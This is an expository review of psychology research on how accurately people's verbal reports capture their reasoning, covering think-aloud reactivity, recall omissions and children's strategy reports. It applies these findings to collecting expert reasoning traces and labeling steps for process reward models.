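Researchers calculate an omission rate by checking an expert's account against a list of steps. Nobody has a complete record of what a surgeon knows, so researchers build the list from what experts tell them. If every expert leaves out the same step, it never gets onto the list and isn't counted as an omission.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each expert mentions a proportion p of the true steps, and that what one expert forgets has nothing to do with what another forgets. Then n experts together should mention this proportion:

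1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each expert independently had a 44% chance of reporting any given step, the rate in the surgeons' unprompted recall, three experts together would cover about 82% of the steps and six would cover 97%. Pooling their reports would then fill in most of the steps that individual experts leave out.

But suppose that 30% of the steps are so automatic that no expert ever mentions them. Each expert still mentions 44% of all steps, but only from the other 70%. Three experts would now cover about 66%, and adding more could never raise coverage above 70%. If the researchers used the pooled 66% as their gold standard, each expert would seem to mention two-thirds of the steps, when the true figure was 44%. These numbers are invented, and interviews with prompts should do better than free recall, but the example shows why experts can agree with one another and still all omit the same steps.

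Comparing surgeons with a pooled list can also overstate how much they leave out. Surgeons may do the same procedure differently, so the list may include steps that some of them never take. If a surgeon doesn't mention a step because they never take it, the comparison still counts it as an omission. The 2014 comparison is therefore better evidence of what a trainee would miss than of how accurately surgeons describe their own work.

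Steps that have become automatic pose an even more basic problem. If a surgeon finds the right place to cut without consciously deciding, a report that doesn't mention a decision may be a complete record of what the surgeon attended to. It would still be inadequate for a beginner, who does have to decide. Adding the decision would make the report more useful for teaching but a less accurate account of what the surgeon did.

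### The sugar factory

Laboratory studies of control tasks seem to separate skill more sharply from the ability to describe it. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984), people practised controlling simulated systems on a computer and then filled in a written questionnaire about how the systems behaved. Practice made them significantly better at control but had no effect on how well they answered the questions.

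One of the systems was a sugar factory. On each turn, the player chooses how many workers to employ and sees how much sugar results. The aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. The player doesn't know the rule, which is:

Pₜ = 2 × Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here Pₜ is this turn's output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. The program keeps output between 1,000 and 12,000 tons, and on about two-thirds of turns it also adds or subtracts 1,000 tons at random. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and the player sets the workforce at 900. Without the random part, output would rise to 12,000 tons (2 × 9 − 6 = 12). If the player then kept 900 workers, it would fall back to 6,000 (2 × 9 − 12 = 6). These rules help explain why players struggled to describe what was going on.

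Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to do worse on the questions. The average correlation across ten comparisons was −0.31, though individual correlations ranged from −0.80 to 0.21. Broadbent and others took this as evidence for two ways of learning. One is selective, effortful and reportable, and the other is a passive build-up of experience about what goes with what. They suggested that the two might interfere with each other.

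Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) made the main challenge in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. They point out that the questions were about what would happen with different combinations of starting output and number of workers, of which there are 144. A good player soon gets output near the target and keeps it there, so sees only a few combinations, while a bad player sees many more and is more likely to come across the ones on the questionnaire. Bad players could therefore score higher on the questions even if there is only one kind of learning.

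In their first experiment, 38 students each played two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, students who spent more turns on target had indeed seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). The direct correlation between turns on target and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.73 when Buchner and colleagues left out ten students who seemed to have learned either very little or a great deal. But they had used the same two scores to group the students, so the −0.73 is weaker evidence than it looks.

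The second experiment by Buchner and colleagues supported only part of the explanation. Students whose target changed every round saw more combinations than those with a fixed target (39.5 against 31.1), but they answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24). Buchner and colleagues had expected them to answer more correctly. They suggest that these students saw too many combinations to remember any of them well.

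A less prominent result from the same work may matter more for self-reports. Five of the 38 students wrote that it was important to keep the workforce at about 900 for an output of 9,000 tons. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 players who hired 900 workers every turn, and these players were on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30. The real students averaged 7.6 in the first round and 9.1 in the second. So a rule that fits in one sentence does at least as well as the average student, and a questionnaire about individual combinations would miss it.

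People who fail to answer the experimenter's questions may therefore still be able to report their own method. Someone might have used the 900-worker rule, been fully aware of it, and still scored badly. Ericsson and Simon raise a similar objection to older studies of concept learning, in which researchers marked people down for not stating the concept as the experimenter defined it. Those people may have been using another rule or remembering examples.

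Buchner and colleagues limit their conclusion to the negative correlations and say that it has no bearing on other evidence from such tasks. In a review, Dienes and Berry (1997) still maintained that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to describe freely to others how to make the decisions. In a later pair of experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that a crucial factor was how noticeable the relationship was between people's actions and the results. In algebra, each line follows visibly from the one before, so the sugar factory task is probably a poor guide to how well a mathematician can report a calculation. It may be a better guide to how well they can report hunches about which approach to try, where the reward comes much later and has many possible causes.

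Skill doesn't always reduce what people can say, either. Buchner and colleagues, citing Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989), expect that someone with enough experience of the factory may eventually work out a rule like the equation and then do well at both controlling the factory and answering questions about it. Ericsson and Simon describe a similar pattern in Wilson's experiments from the 1970s. People learned to sort items and wrote down their rules, and Wilson checked how well the written rules alone could reproduce their sorting. The rules were almost complete at the start of learning and again once people had mastered the concept, but less so in between. Practice seems to make people less aware of the steps in a routine, but a principle they have consciously worked out can remain easy to state.

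### The gaps in an expert's trace

Expert-written traces therefore probably have gaps in predictable places. For example, to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, a problem from PRM800K, an expert might write "2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000" and stop. The line is correct, but it omits the decision to look at prime factors, the observation that only 2 and 5 matter because 200,000 has no others, and the count of fives in 20!, which come from 5, 10, 15 and 20. The expert may have left these out because they didn't feel like steps.

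If experts left out steps at random, a large dataset would fill most of the gaps, as in the calculation that gave 97% for six people. But if fluency causes the omissions, experts with similar training will tend to leave out the same steps, and adding more of their solutions would repeat the gaps and make them look like normal practice. A model trained to imitate those solutions would learn to jump from the problem to the factorisation.

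Leaving out a step does harm when the expert is fluent at it and the model isn't. A language model that reliably computes 4 × 6, for example, doesn't need the trace to explain it. The steps a model gets wrong may not be the ones a human beginner would find hard, so neither the expert nor a teacher is well placed to guess which omissions matter.

A step that an expert leaves out can't be labeled. If someone marks all of the expert's reported steps as good, a PRM gets a positive example of the factorisation but none of the decision to look at primes. An annotator following the PRM800K instructions may even reject the factorisation line as too hard to verify, so the same line could be a good example under one labeling scheme and a bad one under another.

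If someone asks the expert to go back and fill in the gaps, which is a Level 3 request in Ericsson and Simon's terms, the expert may work out what the steps must have been. The added steps are acceptable for a PRM if someone checks that they are sound. They are less acceptable for a dataset that claims to show how experts think, because they may describe how the expert would teach the problem.

Another option is to recruit people with less practice. Ericsson and Simon note that experts may be unable to put into words what novices can. A student who learned about prime factors last month might well say, "What's 200,000 made of? Just twos and fives." That student is also more likely than an expert to miscount the fives, so the fuller report would need more checking.

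## Does thinking aloud change how people reason?

On average, plain thinking aloud has almost no effect on how well people do a task. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while they worked with people who worked in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, so thinking aloud accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of speaking tended to make tasks take longer.

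This is close to what Ericsson and Simon predicted, though Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, so he had a stake in the result. An average near zero could also mean that thinking aloud helps with some tasks and harms others. Someone recording people as they solve one kind of problem, such as competition mathematics, needs to know the effect on those problems, which could be far from the average.

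*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes one large exception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the figure that completes a patterned grid, older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points, but younger adults didn't benefit. Thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The researchers suspected that it helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but they found no evidence for this when they tested it.

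### Better at gambles, worse at addition

Russo and colleagues found effects in both directions within one experiment. Their 24 students each did four tasks in separate sessions, with a different reporting condition each time. They thought aloud during one task, worked silently with no report on another, and worked silently on the other two but reported their thoughts after each problem. Each task had 45 scored problems, and six students did it under each of the main conditions, giving 270 trials for each combination of task and condition.

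In the gambles task, students had to pick the bet with the higher expected payoff. One choice was between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. Multiplying each chance by its payoff gives about $2.21 and $2.32, so the second bet is slightly better. Another task was to add three three-digit numbers mentally, working from right to left. The others were five-letter anagrams and Raven's matrices.

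| Task | What the theory suggested | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Time when thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | No effect, except perhaps on speed | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
| Mental addition | Possible disruption, because the task fills short-term memory | 14 points lower | 7% longer |
| Anagrams | No effect, except perhaps on speed | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Raven's matrices | Possible disruption, because people must put images into words | No significant change | 7% longer |

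Thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy across the four tasks combined. A meta-analysis that included only this overall result would have missed both large changes.

The drop on the addition task fits Ericsson and Simon's theory reasonably well, since they had warned that speaking could disrupt tasks that require people to keep rehearsing partial results. But the gambles should have been safe under the theory, and accuracy changed the most there. Raven's matrices looked doubtful, yet it was the only task with no significant change in either accuracy or time. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably use the theory to identify safe tasks in advance, and should compare speakers with a silent group. The Raven's result is perhaps weaker evidence for this than the gambles result, because Ericsson and Simon expected that putting images into words would mainly slow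 people down.

Russo and colleagues propose four possible causes, which could operate together. Speaking takes mental resources that the task may need. Hearing one's own voice may make partial results easier to remember. Having to report may lead people to reflect on their methods and improve them over many trials. People who know that an experimenter will hear their mistakes may try harder.

Russo and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop in accuracy on the addition task to competition for resources, and the gain on the gambles to extra effort. Multiplying percentages by dollar amounts is tedious, and people can easily lose accuracy by simplifying the calculation. If the students stopped taking such shortcuts because someone was listening, their transcripts could accurately record the multiplication they did and still be poor evidence of how they choose when alone. A report can therefore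 be accurate (veridical) even if giving it changed the reasoning (reactive). Russo and colleagues also point out that people may be as motivated in some real work as they are when speaking to an experimenter, in which case working silently in the laboratory would be less natural than thinking aloud there.

Accuracy also changed in some conditions where students worked silently but knew they would have to report afterwards, so speaking aloud can't be the whole explanation.

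The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Each comparison involved six students who thought aloud and six others who didn't. The analysis accounted for differences in students' overall ability, but each student did each task under only one condition, so it couldn't separate the effect of speaking from a student's particular talent for that task. Some of the 20 points could reflect which students thought aloud during the gambles.

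Earlier evidence was also mixed. Russo and colleagues found seven previous studies designed to test whether thinking aloud is reactive, and four reported some effect. In three of those, people took longer, and in the fourth they solved fewer problems in a fixed time. Another seven studies had checked for reactivity only in passing and found none, but they were generally smaller, and some measured only accuracy or only time. Russo and colleagues also worry that researchers who found their method reactive may not have published the result.

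### The Game of 24 with and without speech

In their Game of 24 study, Wurgaft and colleagues made a larger comparison, between 640 people who thought aloud and 60 who were not asked to speak. The controls solved 53% of their puzzles and the speakers solved 49% of the same ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The speakers also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7, and this difference is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.008).

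Of the 640 speakers, at most 96 had the same puzzles as the controls. The study had 20 sets of ten puzzles, with 32 speakers per set, and the controls got only three of the sets. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the true loss from speaking could be anywhere from zero to about eight percentage points.

Wurgaft and colleagues also had to drop 19% of the speakers' trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game. They couldn't apply the same filter to people they hadn't asked to speak. Since people tend to go quiet on hard problems, the discarded trials may have been harder than average. If so, dropping them made the speakers look better than they were.

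Some of the extra seven seconds may come from being prompted to speak rather than from speaking itself. Every 20 seconds, software checked how much each speaker was saying and told the quiet ones to say more. Russo and colleagues advise against frequent prompts because they can disturb the task, and in their own experiment they needed to prompt only about once in 50 trials.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether the same puzzles were hard for speakers and controls. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at 0.79 between speakers and controls. This was not significantly different from the correlation of 0.83 between two random groups of speakers, using groups of the same size. Average times on each puzzle correlated at 0.95. These correlations would probably have been lower if, for example, speaking had made puzzles with division much harder without affecting the others.

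### What equal accuracy leaves untested

People can solve the same puzzles equally often using different methods. Suppose Mira, playing silently, tends to look at all four numbers and wait for a promising pair to stand out. When she has to speak, she might work through the sums one by one, because that gives her something to say, and still find the same solution in about the same time. A model trained on her transcript would learn the one-by-one search, which she uses only when asked to talk.

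The silent players left no transcripts to compare with the speakers'. Many puzzles have more than one solution, so researchers could compare which solutions each group entered on the screen. This would be a better test than accuracy alone, though it wouldn't detect differences in the attempts players abandoned.

Some evidence suggests that thinking aloud can change how people reach a decision without changing what they decide. Russo and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti on how people choose products. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on which product people chose. Everyone then thought aloud during a second choice, and the researchers used those reports to infer how people had made the first one. Those who had thought aloud the first time seemed to have organised their first choice more around the products' features and less around the brands. This evidence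 is indirect because it depends on reports from a later choice, but the researchers would not have found the difference by comparing only which products people chose.

A similar problem arises with trick questions. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, used a test made up of them. One question asks what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer is second, though many people are tempted to say first. Researchers usually assume that people who answer correctly have stopped to reflect and that those who fall for the trick have not. In the think-aloud recordings, between 19% and 31% of answers didn't fit this assumption. Some people gave the right answer at once, while others had second thoughts and still gave the wrong one.

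Byrd and colleagues found no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right answers or tricked answers. But speaking could change people's reasoning without changing their scores, for example by leading them to reconsider a right answer that they would otherwise have given at once. The comparison was also fairly small, because only the first of the two studies included a control group. Of the 201 participants in total, 47 thought aloud in that study and 52 did not.

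After every answer, people in both the think-aloud and control groups had to say whether the tempting wrong answer had occurred to them. This could have made everyone more careful and hidden some of the effect of thinking aloud. But Byrd and colleagues saw no improvement over the ten questions, which makes this less likely.

### Insight and pictures

Some problems seem to need an idea that arrives all at once. In one familiar example, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son goes to hospital, where the doctor says, "This boy is my son." People get stuck until it occurs to them that the doctor could be the boy's mother.

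Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, argued that speaking interferes with insight. On their account, a useful memory can become more active without the person noticing, and talking keeps attention on ideas that are easier to put into words. In their first two experiments, students who stopped to write down their strategies later solved fewer insight problems than students who stopped to do something unrelated. Ericsson and Simon could explain this result, since asking for strategies goes beyond plain thinking aloud.

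The next two experiments are a stronger challenge because students only had to voice their thoughts. In the first, with 40 students, thinking aloud reduced success on three insight problems but made almost no difference on three step-by-step problems of similar difficulty. In a replication, students who thought aloud did 35 percentage points worse than silent students on the insight problems and less than 2 points worse on the step-by-step problems.

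The replication also included students who got a hint that they might need to look at a problem in a new way. Among these students, those who thought aloud did worse on both kinds of problem, by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on step-by-step ones. Schooler and colleagues had considered this possibility beforehand, because the hint might make people approach step-by-step problems as if they needed an insight. A simpler explanation is that results from about 20 students per group and six problems aren't very stable.

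Later studies have mostly failed to find that thinking aloud has a special effect on insight problems. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, cite a study by Fleck and Weisberg that found no effect on one insight problem, and a study by Weisberg, with 55 people in each group, that found none on three. Gilhooly and colleagues also note that at least two of the three insight problems in the original experiments were largely spatial, such as turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving three, while the step-by-step problems were mainly verbal. The harm in those experiments might therefore have come from having to describe shapes.

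To separate the two explanations, they gave 80 students eight problems of each type. Half of the students thought aloud. The averages below leave out a few problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative.

| Type of problem | Solved in silence | Solved while thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Insight, verbal | 65% | 64% |
| Insight, spatial | 49% | 42% |
| Step-by-step, verbal | 54% | 61% |
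| Step-by-step, spatial | 41% | 35% |

The effect of speaking depended on whether the problems were spatial or verbal, but not detectably on whether they required insight. Even on spatial problems, the loss was only six or seven points, compared with 35 in the earlier experiment. This study is better evidence because it had more students and many more problems.

The difficulty of putting visual material into words might also explain a result from Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*. They asked 60 psychology students to interpret line graphs, such as one showing how nitrogen and plant density together affect maize yield. Students who studied the graphs in silence and then explained them got more right than students who thought aloud throughout (p = 0.005). Students who thought aloud still did worse than the silent group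 when they were left alone in the room or added a summary at the end. Ali and Peebles chose graphs because the information stays in view and should be easy to talk about, so they see the result as evidence against Ericsson and Simon. But people still have to turn a graph into words, and each group had only 15 students.

This pattern is less clear across many studies. Fox and colleagues still found no effect of thinking aloud after allowing for whether a task was mainly visual. Results can conflict even on a single test. On Raven's matrices, thinking aloud made no significant difference to Russo's students, helped the older adults in the experiment that Double and Birney describe, and lowered the success rate of Gilhooly's students from 54% to 41%. That drop was one of 32 comparisons, so it may be a fluke, but the type of task isn't enough to predict the effect. Thinking aloud may well not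 affect mathematicians working on algebra, but this is less certain for geometry.

### Asking people for reasons

Asking people for reasons often changes their reasoning more than asking them only to think aloud, because it can prompt thoughts they wouldn't otherwise have had. Teachers make use of this, since students who explain the steps of a worked example to themselves often learn more than students who only read it. Psychologists call this the self-explanation effect.

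For example, a student might read that 20! contains four factors of 5. If she has to explain why, she may notice that they come from 5, 10, 15 and 20. She could then work out that 30! has seven, because 25 adds two more and 30 adds one. A student who accepted the four without explaining it might not know where to start. In some studies, however, prompts to self-explain had no effect or reduced learning.

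Fox and colleagues found that people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better, which is consistent with this. A dataset of explained solutions could therefore contain better reasoning than the same people would produce in silence. That would help if the goal is to teach a model sound mathematics, but it would make the dataset a misleading record of how people ordinarily solve problems.

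Writing down reasons can also make judgments worse. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Schooler (1991) in which people tasted and rated strawberry jams. The ratings of people who just tasted and rated the jams agreed quite well with those of experts from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The ratings of people who first wrote down reasons for their preferences showed little agreement with the experts' ratings. Wilson and Schooler suggest that writing led people to rely on the parts of the taste they could describe and neglect the rest.

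The written reasons also matched the ratings closely, and they may well have been accurate about the ratings people gave after writing. But people would probably have rated the jams differently if they hadn't been asked for reasons. So despite the match, the reasons are poor evidence of how people judge jam when nobody asks why.

Even asking people to rate their confidence can change how well they reason. In earlier experiments, Double and Birney found that students who rated their confidence after each Raven's problem did better overall than students who didn't. Among older adults, the ratings helped those who were confident in their reasoning and harmed those who weren't. In later work, the effect was weaker when the question used "likely" instead of "confident". Asking labelers how confident they are in each step label might therefore change the labels, and might affect some labelers differently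 from others.

### Do reasons change the labels?

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and required a reason for each judgment. They collected about 10,000 judgments. Once workers had some experience, giving reasons added almost no time. A later version of the work, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), reports that the judgments were also more reliable.

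So asking for reasons can improve labels at little cost, at least for web searches. This may be because workers who must give a reason read the page more carefully, or because they choose the judgment that is easiest to defend. When workers judge relevance, both will often lead to the same answer, since a page that answers the search usually contains a passage they can point to.

For reasoning steps, asking labelers for reasons could make their labels agree more with one another but be less useful for finding dead ends. An experienced player judging Mira's opening move, 8 - 5 = 3, might feel at once that it leads nowhere. To justify a negative label, though, the player would have to show that 3, 3 and 6 can't make 24, which means checking many combinations. It is much easier to write "the subtraction is correct" and mark the step as good. As with the jam, a request for reasons could favour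 the consideration that is easiest to state. This would need to be tested, but the result from web searches doesn't rule it out.

It also matters whether people give a reason before or after they decide. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), researchers typically build datasets of reasons by giving annotators the correct label and asking them to support it. The request can't change the label, but the reasons can't describe how the annotators chose it, because they were given it. In that study, annotators instead chose their own label and marked the words in the text that supported it.

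Reasons can also influence the people who read them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reasons written by language models changed readers' ratings of how plausible an answer was. If labelers see a colleague's or a model's reason before they judge a step, their agreement is weaker evidence that the step is sound.

A project could try to protect its labels by recording each verdict before asking for the reason. This would work for the first item, but after that labelers would expect the question and might choose verdicts they could explain, much as Russo's students changed how they worked when they knew they would have to report afterwards. To measure the effect, the project would need to give some labelers the same steps and never ask them for reasons.

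## How well do people recall the steps they took?

People who report their reasoning only after solving a problem can work in silence, but they have to rely on memory. Russo and colleagues asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after answering each problem. Students who had only their answer to look at during recall still said less on all four tasks than students who thought aloud.

### What students left out within seconds

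When students reported afterwards, they saw either only the answer they had just given, the original problem again, or the problem with a replay of their own eye movements laid over it. The table gives the average number of statements per report.

| Task | Thinking aloud | Afterwards, answer in view | Afterwards, problem in view | Afterwards, problem and eye movements in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
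| Mental addition | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| Gambles | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Anagrams | 13.2 | about 5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Raven's matrices | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

Students who recalled their steps with only the answer in view made 25% fewer statements about addition, and 74% fewer about Raven's matrices, than people thinking aloud. The time a problem took doesn't explain this difference. People working silently took about 14 or 15 seconds on both anagrams and addition, yet reports on anagrams shrank by nearly two-thirds. The losses are more closely related to how much there was to say. Students recalled roughly five to eight statements on every task, and the fewest on the two tasks where people thinking aloud had said the most.

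The kind of task may also matter. Russo and colleagues separate tasks that apply a known procedure, such as addition and gambles, from tasks with many possible approaches, such as anagrams and Raven's matrices. Someone who always adds from right to left can use that routine to infer what they must have done first. Anagrams have no such routine, so a person who turned GORRI into "rigor" can't use one to reconstruct which letter pairs they tried and dropped. Four tasks are too few to tell whether the amount of thinking or the lack of a routine impairs recall more.

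Russo and colleagues also compared initial inferences, which work on the details of the problem, with final inferences, which come just before the answer. They expected students to forget more of the initial ones, at least on the two tasks with a set procedure, because low-level steps resemble one another and are easier to confuse. Students did lose a larger share of initial inferences than final ones on addition (82% and 30%) and on gambles (52% and none). The other tasks didn't follow this pattern. Losses on anagrams were about equal (85% and 80%), and on Raven's matrices students lost more of the final inferences (83%) than of the initial ones (60%).

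Some of these percentages come from small numbers. The 30% loss on addition is a drop from 1.2 final inferences per report to 0.9, which could be chance. The loss of initial inferences, from 3.6 to 0.6, is much less likely to be chance.

### Remembering a step or working it out again

Students' reports on addition problems grew from an average of 10.1 statements to 13.3 when they could see the problem again, and initial inferences rose from 3.6 to 5.2. Russo and colleagues describe the change in total statements as a 32% decrease, but the averages they list give a 32% increase, which is too large to attribute to chance.

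Most likely, some students redid the sum and reported the second attempt. A student looking at 386, 457 and 129 can easily say, "Six and seven, thirteen, and nine, twenty-two, carry two," but the first time may have started with the 7 and the 9, or simply seen that the column came to 22. The reconstructed steps are correct and lead to the right total, so nobody could identify them by checking the arithmetic. Russo and colleagues advise against showing people the original problem while they recall their thoughts, especially when the task has a set procedure.

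The think-aloud reports used as the standard of comparison are also verbal reports, and may be incomplete. Adding three-digit numbers mentally leaves little capacity for talking, so the students who thought aloud may have left out steps that others later remembered. Speaking also made students less accurate on this task, so the think-aloud reports may describe a somewhat different way of adding. Russo and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether each difference is an omission from one kind of report or an invention in the other.

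The same doubt applies to the shorter reports, because people often summarise when they describe afterwards what they did. A student who says "I tried a few letters and then saw it" may remember more than that. On Raven's matrices, showing students the problem again raised the average number of statements from 4.6 to 10.3 and restored initial inferences to the think-aloud level of 5.1. Seeing the pattern may have revived real memories or let students analyse it again, and we can't tell which from the number of statements.

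### Checking children's reports against the clock

To check reports, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from speech. For simple arithmetic they can use solution times, because different methods take different amounts of time. Psychologists used to believe that first and second graders add small numbers by counting on from the larger one, so that a child given 3 + 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, solution times should rise steadily with the smaller number, and on average they did.

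Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes a 1987 experiment in which children explained how they had solved problems. The children named five methods, and most children used at least three. They reported the counting-on method in only 36% of trials.

Siegler then sorted the solution times by the method each child had reported. On trials where children said they had counted on, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in times. For every other reported method, it accounted for less than 40%. If the children had been naming methods at random, this difference would not have appeared.

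A simple case shows how averages had misled people. Suppose a girl remembers the answer on half her trials, which takes her one second. On the other half she counts on, which takes one second plus another second for each count. If the smaller number is s, her average time in seconds is:

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + s) = 1 + s/2

Her average times form a perfectly straight line, though she never counts at two counts per second and half the time doesn't count at all. A researcher who had only those averages would conclude that she always counts on at that speed. Her trial-by-trial reports could contain a fair number of mistakes and still describe what she did better than the averages do.

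*Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* tested 106 Dutch pupils and also found their reports largely consistent with known patterns of speed, accuracy and error. In *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (2008), 59 second and third graders and the adults observing them agreed almost perfectly about how the children had added (kappa = 0.95). But observers can see fingers move and hear whispered counting, so this agreement supports reports of methods with outward signs more than reports of silent ones.

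These checks work on groups of trials, so they can't show whether any single report is accurate. A few false claims of counting on would hardly change the 86%. Siegler found some false reports in a later study with Eric Jenkins, in which four- and five-year-olds solved seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions and explained how they had solved each one. Seven of the nine children discovered counting on during the study. Some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. They may have been describing how they usually added.

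### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, looked for this kind of error systematically, using problems such as 18 + 7 − 7. A child can add 7 and then subtract it, or notice that the sevens cancel and say 18. Calculating takes much longer, so a very fast answer suggests that the child used the shortcut, whatever the child says.

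*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes a study that began with 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session. The children came once a week for eight weeks and said after each problem how they had solved it. In four of the sessions, one group got only problems where the shortcut worked, while the other got an equal mixture of these and ordinary problems such as 18 + 7 − 5.

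The researchers counted a trial as a reported shortcut if the child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that they hadn't added or subtracted. If the child met the first two conditions but claimed to have calculated, the researchers called it an unconscious shortcut.

Almost 90% of the children did not report the shortcut when they first used it. Answers took 12 seconds on average on the three problems before a child's first unreported shortcut, and less than 3 seconds on the shortcut itself. A child who had been taking 12 seconds probably could not suddenly do the full calculation in 3.

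The false reports were also concentrated just before children first reported the shortcut. Among children who practised only on shortcut problems, unreported shortcuts made up 80% of the last three trials before the first reported one, compared with 9% of trials across the whole experiment. Siegler and Stern found that 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it, so most of them had the words to describe it.

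Some of the children may have said that they calculated because they thought a teacher would prefer it, or that skipping the sum was cheating. But they would then have had to lose this worry within a few problems, and it seems more likely that they had not yet noticed they were skipping the sum. Their reports of the steps were wrong under either explanation.

Siegler offers a possible mechanism, as part of a computer simulation of how children discover the shortcut. In the simulation, a strategy becomes reportable once a quantity called its verbalization activation passes a threshold:

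verbalization activation = number of uses × average time per use

Suppose the threshold were 12. A calculation that takes 12 seconds would reach it on first use, but a shortcut that takes 3 seconds would need four uses. New, quick steps would therefore go unreported for a while. Siegler and a colleague designed the simulation to reproduce the children's behaviour, so the formula isn't independent evidence for this delay.

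The simulation is also consistent with the false reports being partly true. It assumes that when a child uses a shortcut without reporting it, the child had begun to calculate and the shortcut interrupted early on. A child who says "I added and took away" may have set out to do that, then noticed the matching numbers before getting far. The report would accurately describe the child's plan, but not how the child reached the answer.

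Experts omit practiced steps because they stop attending to routines they know well, but here the step was missing because it was new, and the report gave a familiar method instead. This kind of error is hard to catch when collecting reasoning traces. The steps "18 + 7 = 25" and "25 − 7 = 18" are both correct, so a labeler would pass them, and the trace would omit the one idea that made the problem easy.

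### How instructions shape what adults report

Adults also vary their methods, even for simple arithmetic. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, notes that Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic addition problems with a procedure rather than by remembering the answer. For 4 + 9, someone might add 10 to get 14 and then take away 1. Researchers usually learn which method people used by asking them. The reason to believe the answers is that, as Ericsson and Simon expect, a procedure leaves intermediate results that people can report, such as the 14. "I just knew it" is harder to interpret, because people might also say it after using a procedure too quickly to notice.

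The main evidence against such reports is a 2001 experiment by Kirk and Ashcraft. According to Metcalfe, it showed that adults' reports of how they do simple arithmetic are very sensitive to bias in the instructions. If the instructions suggest that people normally remember the answers, or normally work them out, the reports may follow the suggestion.

Instructions may change how people solve problems, or only how they describe what they did. In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) had 64 adults multiply single digits under instructions that stressed either speed or accuracy, and asked half of them to report their methods. The instructions most influenced people who were less fluent at arithmetic. This suggests a drawback to recruiting less practised solvers for their fuller reports, since instructions may also affect them more.

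Researchers have tried to replace these reports with a more objective measure. Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007), whose work Metcalfe examines, showed people two numbers to add and then tested whether they recognised one of the originals. A longer procedure should fill memory with intermediate results and make the originals harder to recognise. Recognition took longer after harder sums, rising from 1,180 milliseconds after the smallest to 1,562 after the largest. When people only compared the numbers' sizes, the times were 1,127 and 1,185.

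Metcalfe suspected that people were slower partly because they had just switched away from a difficult task. In an experiment with 24 volunteers, some trials ended by asking instead whether a number was odd or even, which doesn't require remembering the original numbers. People also answered this question more slowly after harder sums, though the slowdown was smaller. Switching tasks therefore caused at least part of the slowdown on the recognition test.

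In later experiments, Metcalfe found that the recognition test failed to detect at least one factor known to affect people's choice of method. Much of what researchers know about those factors comes from self-reports, so this comparison is somewhat biased in their favour. Even so, trial-by-trial reports remain a better guide than either averages or the recognition test when they are sorted and compared with solution times, as in the 1987 experiment.

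### What a replay brings back

Solution times are less helpful for longer problems, where people take many steps in an unpredictable order. Researchers have instead tried to improve recall by showing people a record of what they did.

In *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, Van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005) asked 26 people to find faults in simulated electrical circuits. Each person reported in several ways on different problems. They thought aloud, reported afterwards without a reminder, or reported afterwards while watching a replay of the task with their eye movements, mouse actions and key presses superimposed. The researchers sorted what people said into four kinds of information: actions, reasons based on how circuits work ("why"), strategies ("how"), and comments on their own thinking ("metacognitive").

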